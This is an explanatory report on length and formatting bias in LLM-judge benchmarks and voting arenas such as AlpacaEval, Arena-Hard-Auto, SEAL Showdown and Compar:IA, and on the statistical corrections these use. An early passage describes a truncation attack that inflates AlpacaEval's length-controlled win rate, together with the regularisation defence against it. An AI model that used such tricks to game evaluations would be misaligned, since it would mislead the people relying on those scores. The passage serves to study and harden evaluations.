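The length-normalised version did surprisingly well and was harder to attack than the regression. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it performed better on the other two measures and its output still behaves like a win rate, whereas a win rate divided by a length factor does not.

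The last column gives results for an attack on the length correction. The attacker cuts nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was a predictably low 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate, without any safeguard, was 25.9%.

The attack works because it makes length almost perfectly predict the verdict. The attacker cuts the weaker answers to fragments, which lose, while the full-length answers win. The regression therefore fits the data well with a large length coefficient and a high model term. With the length term set to zero, it predicts that the fragments would often have won had they been longer, even though they came from the weaker answers. The length-balanced win rate is even more vulnerable, because the few answers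 that are still longer than the baseline's after the truncation are all excellent and count for half the score.

Dubois and colleagues added regularisation, a penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes as much as it can to the model term and only the remainder to length. This cut the attacker's win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and had almost no effect on ordinary models. The attack would not have helped in this demonstration anyway, because the three older versions of GPT-4 near the top of the leaderboard had controlled win rates between 30.2% and 38.1% with their answers intact.

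As with Arena's regression, a milder version of the same error can occur without an attacker if a model gives shorter answers to the instructions it handles badly.

### Style control in Arena-Hard-Auto

AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple, and its correction covers only length. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, and later gave it a broader correction. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had an LLM rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer to each prompt before comparing the tested model's answer with a baseline answer from an early version of GPT-4. It judges each pair in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry regression turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate against the baseline.

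The style-controlled version adds relative differences in length, headers, bold text and lists, as Arena's regression does. For markdown, Li and colleagues divide the count of each element by the number of tokens, while LMSYS used raw counts. If one answer is twice as long as another but has the same density of each element, the two differ only in length under Li and colleagues' method, rather than on all four features as they would with raw counts.

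Li and colleagues tested the correction by giving models instructions about style. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Instruction | Average tokens | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

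Asking for detail raised the raw score by nine points, and style control removed the whole advantage. The same happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Li and colleagues concluded that a developer could not game the controlled scores through length or markdown.

In the markdown row, however, the correction may go too far. The extra formatting raised the raw score only from 44.5 to 44.9 at about the same length, yet style control took ten points off the heavily formatted version and fewer than three off the ordinary one. Perhaps the instruction made the answers worse and the judge missed this because of the formatting, in which case the deduction was right. Or perhaps the judge didn't reward the extra markdown, and the regression deducted points the model had never gained. The scores fit both explanations, so someone would have to check the content of the answers separately to tell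 them apart.

Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking of 20 models had a 98.6% rank correlation with Arena's ranking on hard English prompts when both were style-controlled. The correlation was 94.9% when only Arena's ranking was style-controlled. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had an 88.1% correlation with the same style-controlled Arena ranking. Dubois and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation of 98%, but they compared AlpacaEval with a different ranking, and Li and colleagues included only 20 leading models, which are harder to rank than a mixture of strong and weak ones.

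According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code repository, version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and still offers style control. The results above come from the original version with its 2023 judge, so they do not show how well the correction works with the newer judges.

### Length as a carrier of information

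Both corrections try to remove the effect of length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked why judges reward length. They assumed that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length. They measured it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text one could not have predicted.

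To separate length from information, Hu and colleagues pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row and compared the result with the single copy. The tripled answer, which was longer but no more informative, won less than half the time. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details also lost to its normal ones. Comprehensive answers, however, beat the normal ones, which in turn beat concise ones. So the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, did not reward length as such. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo for detailed, relevant and logical answers, which the researchers called "Quality Enhancement", raised its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 70.16%.

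The split into two parts is an assumption, and entropy is a crude measure of useful information, since a paragraph of surprising but irrelevant facts also has high entropy. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a related problem with judges that compare answers about images. These judges were right more than 65% of the time on a benchmark where the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. A preference for information can therefore also be a bias if the judge doesn't check whether the information is true.

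Hu and colleagues also proposed another way to control for length, AdapAlpaca. They had GPT-4 write five baseline answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each tested answer with the baseline from its own band. This replaces the regression's prediction with an actual comparison at similar length. They then asked people to judge the same pairs.

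| GPT-4 Turbo's answers | People, original baseline | LLM judge, original baseline | Length-controlled estimate | People, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues found that the length-controlled estimate missed people's verdicts on the original baseline by 7 to 24 points, and concluded that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But those people judged answers of different lengths, whereas the estimate is for answers of equal length. The matched column is a fairer comparison, and there the estimate misses by about 6, 2 and 10 points. It is good for the detailed answers but poor for the Quality Enhancement ones, whose advantage the regression removed entirely although people still preferred them at matched length. The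 matched column is also imperfect, because answers may lose quality when GPT-4 lengthens or shortens them to fit a word count.

People in this test disliked concise answers more than the judge did. A correction that brings a judge's scores closer to preferences at equal length can therefore move them further from people's choices between the answers as written.

Matching lengths can also show how much of a training gain remains at equal length. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise preferences without a separate reward model. DPO made the answers roughly 40% longer. It raised win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against baselines matched for length, so most of the improvement remained.

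### Judge scores against tests with known answers

A judge without length bias could still reward the wrong things. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges' preferences track abilities that can be measured objectively. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into SOS-Bench, in which every question has a known answer. They then compared language models' scores on SOS-Bench with their standard Arena-Hard-Auto scores, which don't control for style. The table shows three 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, each named for its training data, before and after DPO.

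| Training data | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's scores rose by at least half in every case, while world knowledge fell slightly. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model became clearly safer. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard-Auto would have concluded that the Magpie model had improved enormously.

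To find the reason, Feuer and colleagues had judges rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and give an overall verdict. Across the models they tested, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. In another test, changing one important fact in each answer lowered a model's score by 13%, while compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%.

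These results show that judge scores can rise without any gain in knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that style is the cause. A judge that has picked a winner may rate it highly on every criterion, and "style" is the vaguest of the five, so the style score may just repeat the overall verdict. One wrong fact in a long answer is a smaller change than compressing the whole answer. And SOS-Bench does not measure clarity of explanation, which a judge may reasonably reward.

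Rankings from human votes don't closely match these tests either. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. Chatbot Arena's human ranking had a correlation of 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM. With only eight models, the difference between the judge and the voters could easily be due to chance.

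### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Most of these results depend on judges from 2023 and 2024, and recent measurements disagree about whether newer judges still favour length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with expert verdicts. The highest correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between answers was 0.010, and the paper suggests that developers no longer need to prioritise length bias when they check a judge.

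In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used pairs of answers that differed only in style and found large biases in several of the same models. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In others, one answer used markdown and the other gave the same content in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

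| Judge | Bias towards longer answer (Soumik) | Bias towards markdown (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.004 |

The two studies can both be right, because a judge's preference for longer answers may rarely decide the verdict when the answers differ in quality, but will decide it when they differ only in length. The near-zero correlations are still hard to interpret. Better answers are often somewhat longer, so even an unbiased judge would normally show some correlation between length and verdict. If the longer answers in MT-Bench were slightly worse, a real bias towards length could offset that and leave the correlation near zero. Norman and colleagues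 also used a single judging prompt and switched off the models' reasoning, and they warn against concluding that the problem is solved.

Soumik's sample is small. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro show a clear preference for length. Each of the five judges preferred a complete answer to one cut to 40% of its length at least 88% of the time, so none of them ignored missing content. The markdown result is stronger. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. That gap is wide, though two annotators can't represent readers in general.

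The difference between LLM judges and people is smaller where researchers have compared their length bias. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for people.

Because judges differ this much, a developer who switches judges, for example from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4, needs to fit the regression again to get a new length coefficient. AlpacaEval's formula would also leave most of the markdown preference in place because it has no term for formatting. Dubois and colleagues point out, though, that the regression can include other biases as additional features.

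## Separating the effects of bold, lists and length when they occur together

The long answer about boiling water on Everest scores higher than the one-sentence answer on every style feature, so a vote for it doesn't show which feature helped. A regression can separate the effects only by using other votes, in which a long answer was plain or a short one was full of bullets. Such pairs are fairly rare, because long answers usually have more formatting. Since the features mostly rise and fall together, the effect the regression assigns to each one depends on which others are included. In Arena's 2024 votes, for instance, adding length cut LMSYS's coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031.

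### Three style features in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI launched the SEAL Showdown leaderboard in September 2025, using votes from its own chat application. People talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a side-by-side comparison of two anonymous answers, one from that model and one from another. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 89% of the users had a college education, and most prompts were everyday conversation, with coding at 12%.

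The regression has three style features, which are the differences in token count, number of markdown elements and loading time. The token difference is raw, as in AlpacaEval. Scale AI counts markdown elements in the parse tree, the structure a program builds when it turns typed symbols into displayed formatting. Using a single total avoids having to separate the effects of headers, bold and lists, but it assumes that a header and a bullet have the same effect. A separate term accounts for any advantage for the model the person was already using.

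An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the one it was compared with won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These rates sum to 87%, and ties probably account for the other 13%. The rates are unadjusted, so if stronger models also write longer answers, part of the gap is due to their strength.

Scale AI then ran the regression with each feature separately and with all three together. A model's rank is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, so ties are common.

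| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

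Gemini 2.5 Flash answers quickly and at length. It rose to 3rd when Scale AI controlled only for loading time and fell to 10th when only length was controlled for. OpenAI's o3 rose to 5th when only markdown was controlled for, but the other two controls lowered it, and with all three it returned to 9th. Controlling for a single feature could therefore have made either model look underrated or overrated, depending on the feature chosen.

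o3 and o4-mini lost votes for a reason that had little to do with the content of their answers. Scale AI called the models through their APIs, the interfaces that software uses, and displayed whatever came back. These two often returned plain text. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* explains that, starting with a version of o1 from December 2024, its reasoning models avoid markdown in the API unless the developer's instructions begin with a line that turns it back on. Scale AI chose not to prompt for formatting. The case for adjusting is unusually strong here, since one added line might have changed how these answers looked.

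The rank changes were larger by November 2025, when the leaderboard had more models. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, an update on 22 models, style control lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 12th and raised o3 from 17th to 11th.

### The apparent preference for slower answers

In Showdown's regression, slower answers also won more often. Scale AI suggested that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but warned that an unmeasured confounder could also explain the result. The amount of reasoning could be such a confounder, because a model that reasons for longer on a particular prompt may give a better answer as well as a slower one, and the regression has no term for how much the model reasoned.

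The results in the November update do not fit a simple preference for slower responses. Scale AI tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, and more effort generally means a longer wait. With style control, the low setting ranked 14th, the medium 19th and the high 21st. Without it, low and medium tied for 18th and high ranked 20th. This evidence is indirect because the effort setting also changes the answer.

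Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found a better test on Compar:IA, the French government's arena. On days when a model's provider is busy, all of that model's answers slow down, whatever the question. The researchers measured how slow each answer was for its model and length, then used other visitors' delays with the same model that day to isolate the part due to congestion. Across 80,205 votes, slower answers did no better. The 95% interval for doubling the wait ran from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. An answer 2.7 times as long as its rival won about 14 points more often. Showdown's result therefore probably reflects something that accompanies slowness, although its users and models were different.

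Whether an answer appeared gradually or all at once did affect how often it won. In March 2026, Compar:IA began reusing stored answers to repeated prompts to save money. A random draw decided whether a visitor got a stored answer or a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while stored ones appeared in full within a fraction of a second. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. A comparison based on the random draw found a similar penalty of 26 percentage points for stored answers.

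Voters also called the stored version of a text superficial or incorrect more often, even though the words were identical. Their stated reasons therefore don't reliably show what influenced them. Style control could not have detected this effect, because every feature of the text was the same.

### How a regression divides shared credit

Suppose that bold text and length each add 0.10 to the log-odds of winning per standard deviation, and that their correlation is 0.8. A regression with bold as its only style feature would give it a coefficient of about 0.18, which is its own effect of 0.10 plus 0.8 × 0.10 from length. A regression with only length would also give about 0.18. Adding the two estimates gives a gain of 0.36 for an answer one standard deviation ahead on both, but the true gain is 0.20.

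A regression that includes both bold and length estimates their combined effect well but their separate effects less precisely. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, the margin of error for each coefficient is 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or 1.67, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. If the estimate for bold is too high, the one for length will usually be too low. These errors largely cancel in the score correction for a model whose answers are both long and heavily formatted, so that correction can still be fairly accurate, but they don't cancel for a model that writes long, plain answers.

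More votes would narrow these margins, but they would not correct for a confounder that is missing from the regression, such as thoroughness.

### The French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues included far more features in their study of Compar:IA. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the arena as a free public service that needs no account. It opened in October 2024, and schools and universities use it widely. About 89% of the prompts are in French, and nearly a third are about science or education.

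The study uses 137,293 votes on French conversations, not counting ties, and ranks the 116 models with at least 100 votes each. Zilinskas and colleagues rebuilt the text that each voter could see when voting. In 11% of cases the conversation continued after the vote, so measuring all of it would have linked the vote to text written later. They also removed the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering.

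They measured five kinds of formatting, length, and several properties of the language, including readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Like Scale AI, they used raw differences between the two answers, which they then standardised. A standard deviation therefore means something different here than in LMSYS's regression, so the two sets of coefficients are not comparable.

The results are percentage changes in the odds of winning. A 19% increase turns even odds into 1.19 to 1, a 54% chance of winning, which is equivalent to a gain of about 30 Arena points.

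| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The regressions for all three columns also include a term for each model. The last column covers only the 127,092 votes for which every language measure was available, and it limits the influence of extreme differences. On those same votes, the estimate for bold was +20.4% when the regression included only formatting, so the added features, not the smaller sample, explain its fall to +11.0%.

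Multiplying the five figures in the "Alone" column suggests that an answer one standard deviation ahead on all five features would slightly more than double its odds. Doing the same with the next column gives an increase of only 44%, because the separate estimates count much of the same advantage several times.

Once the regression includes an answer's length, bold text and headers, the number of bullets adds little. The estimated effect of lists nearly disappears, falling to +1.7%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This does not show that French voters are indifferent to bullets. Bold text keeps more of its effect, with a 95% interval from +8.8% to +13.6%.

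Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether formatting features interact, for example whether bold helps more in an answer that already has headers. They found no reliable interaction in any of the ten pairs, but caution that several features are rare and overlap heavily, so the test could have missed one.

### Length and varied vocabulary

In the full regression, length raises the odds of winning by only 8.3% per standard deviation. This understates the effect of length, because part of it is captured by the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Longer texts repeat common words more, so their TTR is lower, and a TTR one standard deviation higher lowers the odds of winning by 26.3%. A long answer therefore gains through both the length term and its low TTR. Before Zilinskas and colleagues added the language measures, length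 had the largest coefficient.

To measure word variety separately from length, Zilinskas and colleagues also used the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which computes the type-token ratio for words 1 to 50, then words 2 to 51, and so on, and averages the results. MATTR had almost no correlation with length, and an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. They consider MATTR and bold the two most stable features in the study. The estimated increase in odds ranged from 11.7% to 13.3% when they used another measure of variety, ignored common function words, or ignored capitalised words to exclude names.

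But the 16.8% probably overstates the advantage of a varied answer. At a given length, an answer with more varied vocabulary tends to score higher on both MATTR and the ordinary ratio. It gains from one and loses from the other, so the net advantage is smaller. The alternative measures don't settle this, because Zilinskas and colleagues kept the ordinary ratio in the regression when they tested them. They also warn that varied vocabulary may reflect specific, technical content more than good writing.

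Length mattered much more when the answers were short. Among shorter answers, one extra standard deviation of length raised the odds by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. This supports the assumption behind AlpacaEval's tanh function that extra length has diminishing returns. MATTR showed the opposite pattern, raising the odds by 4.5% among shorter answers and 16.5% among longer ones. Readability scores and average sentence length added almost nothing.

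Removing the model terms from the regression raises the estimate for bold from +11.0% to +29.1%, and the estimate for average sentence length from +2.3% to +23.7%. Popular models tend to write longer sentences, but once the regression accounts for which model wrote an answer, sentence length has almost no association with the vote.

All these features together are weak predictors of which model will win a particular vote. A regression with the model names and formatting classified 63.5% of the votes correctly, and the full version classified 64.2%. Each was tested on the same votes used to fit it.

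The results changed little when Zilinskas and colleagues excluded pairings that visitors had chosen and kept only the random ones. The effect of bold was then +12.4% and that of MATTR +16.0%, though the effect of length fell from +8.3% to +5.0%. The data have no user identifiers, which is a more serious limitation on a site popular with schools, where one pupil may cast many votes and a class may enter the same prompt. The margins of error treat each vote as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

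### Bold text matters less in longer conversations

About 11% of the votes came after two or more exchanges with the models. In the formatting-only regression, formatting had a weaker association with those votes than with votes after a single exchange.

| Feature | One exchange | Several exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
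| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

With length and language included, bold fell from +15.8% to +3.1%, while MATTR fell only from +16.2% to +13.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues offer an explanation from educational psychology, where "signalling" means using headings, emphasis or pointers to show learners what is important. A 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, covering 103 studies and 12,201 participants, found that signalling improved learning on average. Bold text may similarly help voters by showing them where to look. This help would matter most after one exchange, before voters have seen how each model follows further instructions and handles corrections.

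The meta-analysis offers limited support for the last step, because its test did not show that signalling helps people less when they already know the subject. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge this and present their explanation as a hypothesis. They also note that people choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different prompts or goals from those who stop.

The way the study counts formatting may also contribute. It sums the counts over all the exchanges in a conversation, so the gaps between two models are larger in long conversations. If voters respond to proportions, each additional bold phrase will appear to matter less in those conversations. But the same should apply to lists and length, whose estimates fell much less, so the counting method can't be the whole explanation.

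If the signalling explanation is right, randomly adding or removing bold text in otherwise identical answers should change votes more after one exchange than after several. No one has yet run this experiment on Compar:IA.

### Different tasks, different coefficients

Zilinskas and colleagues also fitted the formatting regression separately for different kinds of request. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval excludes zero.

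| Task | Votes | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%* | +6.4% |
| List or table | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.8%* |
| Summary | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | +10.3% |

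Bold text is associated with winning in almost every category except translation, where there is seldom a reason to emphasise anything. Code blocks help in answers about code and seem to hurt in creative or professional writing, but a single coefficient estimated from all votes is close to zero and hides this difference. A leaderboard that uses this coefficient would correct too little for code blocks on programming requests and in the wrong direction on writing.

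These figures are rough because the prompts were sorted into tasks by keyword rules whose accuracy was not checked, and about a third of the prompts fitted none of the tasks. The study also reports 45 estimates by task and feature, so about two of their intervals would exclude zero by chance even if formatting had no effect. Splitting the votes by subject instead of task gave a positive estimate for bold in all 14 subjects, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics.

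### Thirty-six models move ten ranks or more

Controlling for formatting alone changed the overall ratings only slightly, and the raw and adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.985. The full adjustment lowered the correlation to 0.931 and moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. A plus sign in the table means a model rose.

| Model | Formatting only | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | −19 | −48 |
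| Mistral Small (2603) | −24 | −35 |
| Mistral Large (2512) | −21 | −33 |
| o4-mini | +13 | +28 |
| GPT-5.3 | +18 | +43 |

The models that fell in rank used a lot of formatting, and several of those that rose were more concise. The changes in rank mostly grew when the regression also included length and language, even though the coefficients for individual formatting features shrank. A model's rank depends on the total adjustment across all features, so it can move further even when each formatting feature seems to matter less.

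Only 5.3% of the votes compared two models whose relative order changed when Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting. As on Arena, many models have nearly equal ratings, so a model can move many places in the ranking without changing most predictions of which model will win a comparison.

The live leaderboard shows some even larger moves. Compar:IA controls for length and formatting by default, but visitors can turn the control off. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 1st with the control and 47th without it, while Mistral Medium was 28th with it and 2nd without it. Many people would find the controlled positions more plausible, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this judgement depends on what people already believe about the models. The control also left some odd results, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 15th to 27th, further behind the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which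 was 4th in both rankings.

### Seven benchmarks that don't use votes

If style control mainly removed bias, the adjusted ranking might agree better with tests that have objectively correct answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of their ranking with seven sets of benchmark results from the research group Epoch AI, including only models whose exact version appeared in both sources. The table gives the rank correlations.

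| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting control | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
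| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting did not raise the correlation with any of the seven benchmarks. The differences are small, and each 95% interval includes zero, although the one for FrontierMath ends exactly at zero. The full adjustment correlated less well than the raw ranking with six benchmarks and better with one, and again every interval includes zero.

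The slight declines in all seven results may overstate the evidence that style control makes the ranking worse, because the results are not independent. They use the same Compar:IA rankings and many of the same models, and a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. The comparison also can't show whether the large moves of GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which were among the models that moved most, were improvements, because neither had a match in the Epoch index.

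The results pointed slightly the other way in a comparison with LMArena's rankings, which also come from votes. Formatting control raised the correlation in all four comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.072, but the intervals for these increases also included zero. The largest increase was with LMArena's style-controlled French ranking, as expected, because adjusting both rankings in a similar way should make them more alike. The full adjustment lowered the correlation in all four cases, and its drop of 0.082 against LMArena's raw overall ranking was the only difference whose interval excluded zero.

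### Three descriptive tests

Zilinskas and colleagues then looked for signs of whether formatting itself sways voters or is simply more common in better answers. They first compared each model's rating with its average use of bold, lists and headers. The correlation was 0.60 before style control and 0.46 after it, so models that voters prefer still tend to format more after the adjustment. This is what one would expect if stronger models also organise their answers better. But the ratings before and after style control come from the same votes, and an adjustment that was too small would leave a similar correlation.

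The second test divided the models into three tiers by raw rating and estimated the coefficients for votes within each tier. Bold text raised the odds by 20.3% in the bottom tier, 12.2% in the middle and 13.5% at the top. Lists raised the odds by 13.8% in the bottom tier but lowered them by 5.4% at the top. Perhaps formatting matters more when neither answer is very good. But the tiers depend on the votes, so a model that gained many votes from its formatting may already have moved up a tier.

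The third test found a correlation of −0.98 between a model's average formatting and the change in its rating under style control. This is little more than a check that the adjustment was calculated correctly, since style control will lower the ratings of models that use heavy formatting whether or not their original ratings were deserved.

None of the tests can distinguish a bias from a real part of quality. That would take an experiment that changes the formatting but not the content. Until arenas run one, Zilinskas and colleagues advise them to publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side, specify the adjustments in advance, and state that controlling for length may also remove credit for completeness. In Compar:IA's July 2026 rankings, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was 4th both with and without the adjustment, while GPT-5.3's place depended almost entirely on whether it was applied.

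## Whether style adjustment removes bias or removes quality

On Compar:IA, controlling for formatting did not make the ranking agree more closely with benchmarks that have known answers. Even a clearer result would be hard to interpret, because adjusted and raw rankings estimate different things and neither directly measures which model is better.

A raw Arena score predicts which model would win if each answered in its usual style, while a style-controlled score predicts which would win if the measured style features were equal. Statisticians call the second quantity a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of a cause on an outcome when a mediator, something that lies between them, is held fixed. Here the cause is which model wrote the answer, the outcome is the vote, and the mediator is style. Dubois and colleagues used this idea to design AlpacaEval's correction, and called features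 such as length "undesirable mediators". Whether length is a mediator is a factual question, but more votes can't settle whether it is undesirable, because that depends on what people want from the ranking.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine one model that is good at code and facts but writes tersely, and another that is less often correct but writes long, attractive answers. They say that the question of which is better has no one-dimensional answer, but a leaderboard has only one dimension. The raw leaderboard gives the second model as much credit for style as voters do, and the adjusted leaderboard is meant to give it none.

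### Completeness can look like a preference for length

If a model's longer answers win votes only because some people take length as a sign of effort, adjusting for length removes an advantage that few people would defend. But a model can also win votes with more complete answers, because people like answers that cover what they need to know. Completeness makes answers longer too, so it confounds the link between length and votes, and Arena's regression has no term for it.

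The length coefficient absorbs part of the advantage of completeness, even though a voter would still prefer the more complete of two equally long answers. For example, voters might ignore length but reward completeness, with one standard deviation more of it adding 0.30 to the log-odds of winning. If completeness and length have a correlation of 0.8, a regression that includes only length will give it a coefficient of about 0.8 × 0.30, or 0.24. This is close to Arena's actual estimates of 0.249 in 2024 and 0.238 in 2025.

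A model whose answers are one standard deviation more complete than its rivals', and so 0.8 standard deviations longer, would gain 52 Arena points from these voters. Style control would remove 33 of those points, even though none of the voters were rewarding length itself. One would expect a coefficient of this size from voters who like length for its own sake, voters who like completeness, or a mixture of the two. The figures are invented, so they don't show how real voters behave.

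### Three explanations for the same 60%

Even without confounders, the votes may not contain enough information to separate the effect of length from model strength. Suppose model X's answers are always exactly one standard deviation longer than model Y's, and X wins 60% of the time. The log-odds of X winning are 0.405, or 70 Arena points. The regression has to divide this between the gap in strength and the effect of length, and any two numbers that add up to 0.405 fit the votes equally well. X could even be 35 points weaker than Y, if a standard deviation of length were worth 105 points. More votes of the same kind would not narrow the possibilities.

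The explanations can be told apart if the difference in length varies between votes. The table shows what three of them predict for votes in which X's answer is as long as Y's, and for votes in which it is two standard deviations longer.

| Explanation | Strength gap | Effect of one standard deviation of length | X wins at one standard deviation | X wins at equal length | X wins at two standard deviations |
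|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strength | 70 points | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Some of each | 27 points | 43 points | 60% | 54% | 66% |
| All length | 0 | 70 points | 60% | 50% | 69% |

The middle row uses LMSYS's length coefficient from 2024. With enough votes at equal length, 60%, 54% and 50% are easy to tell apart.

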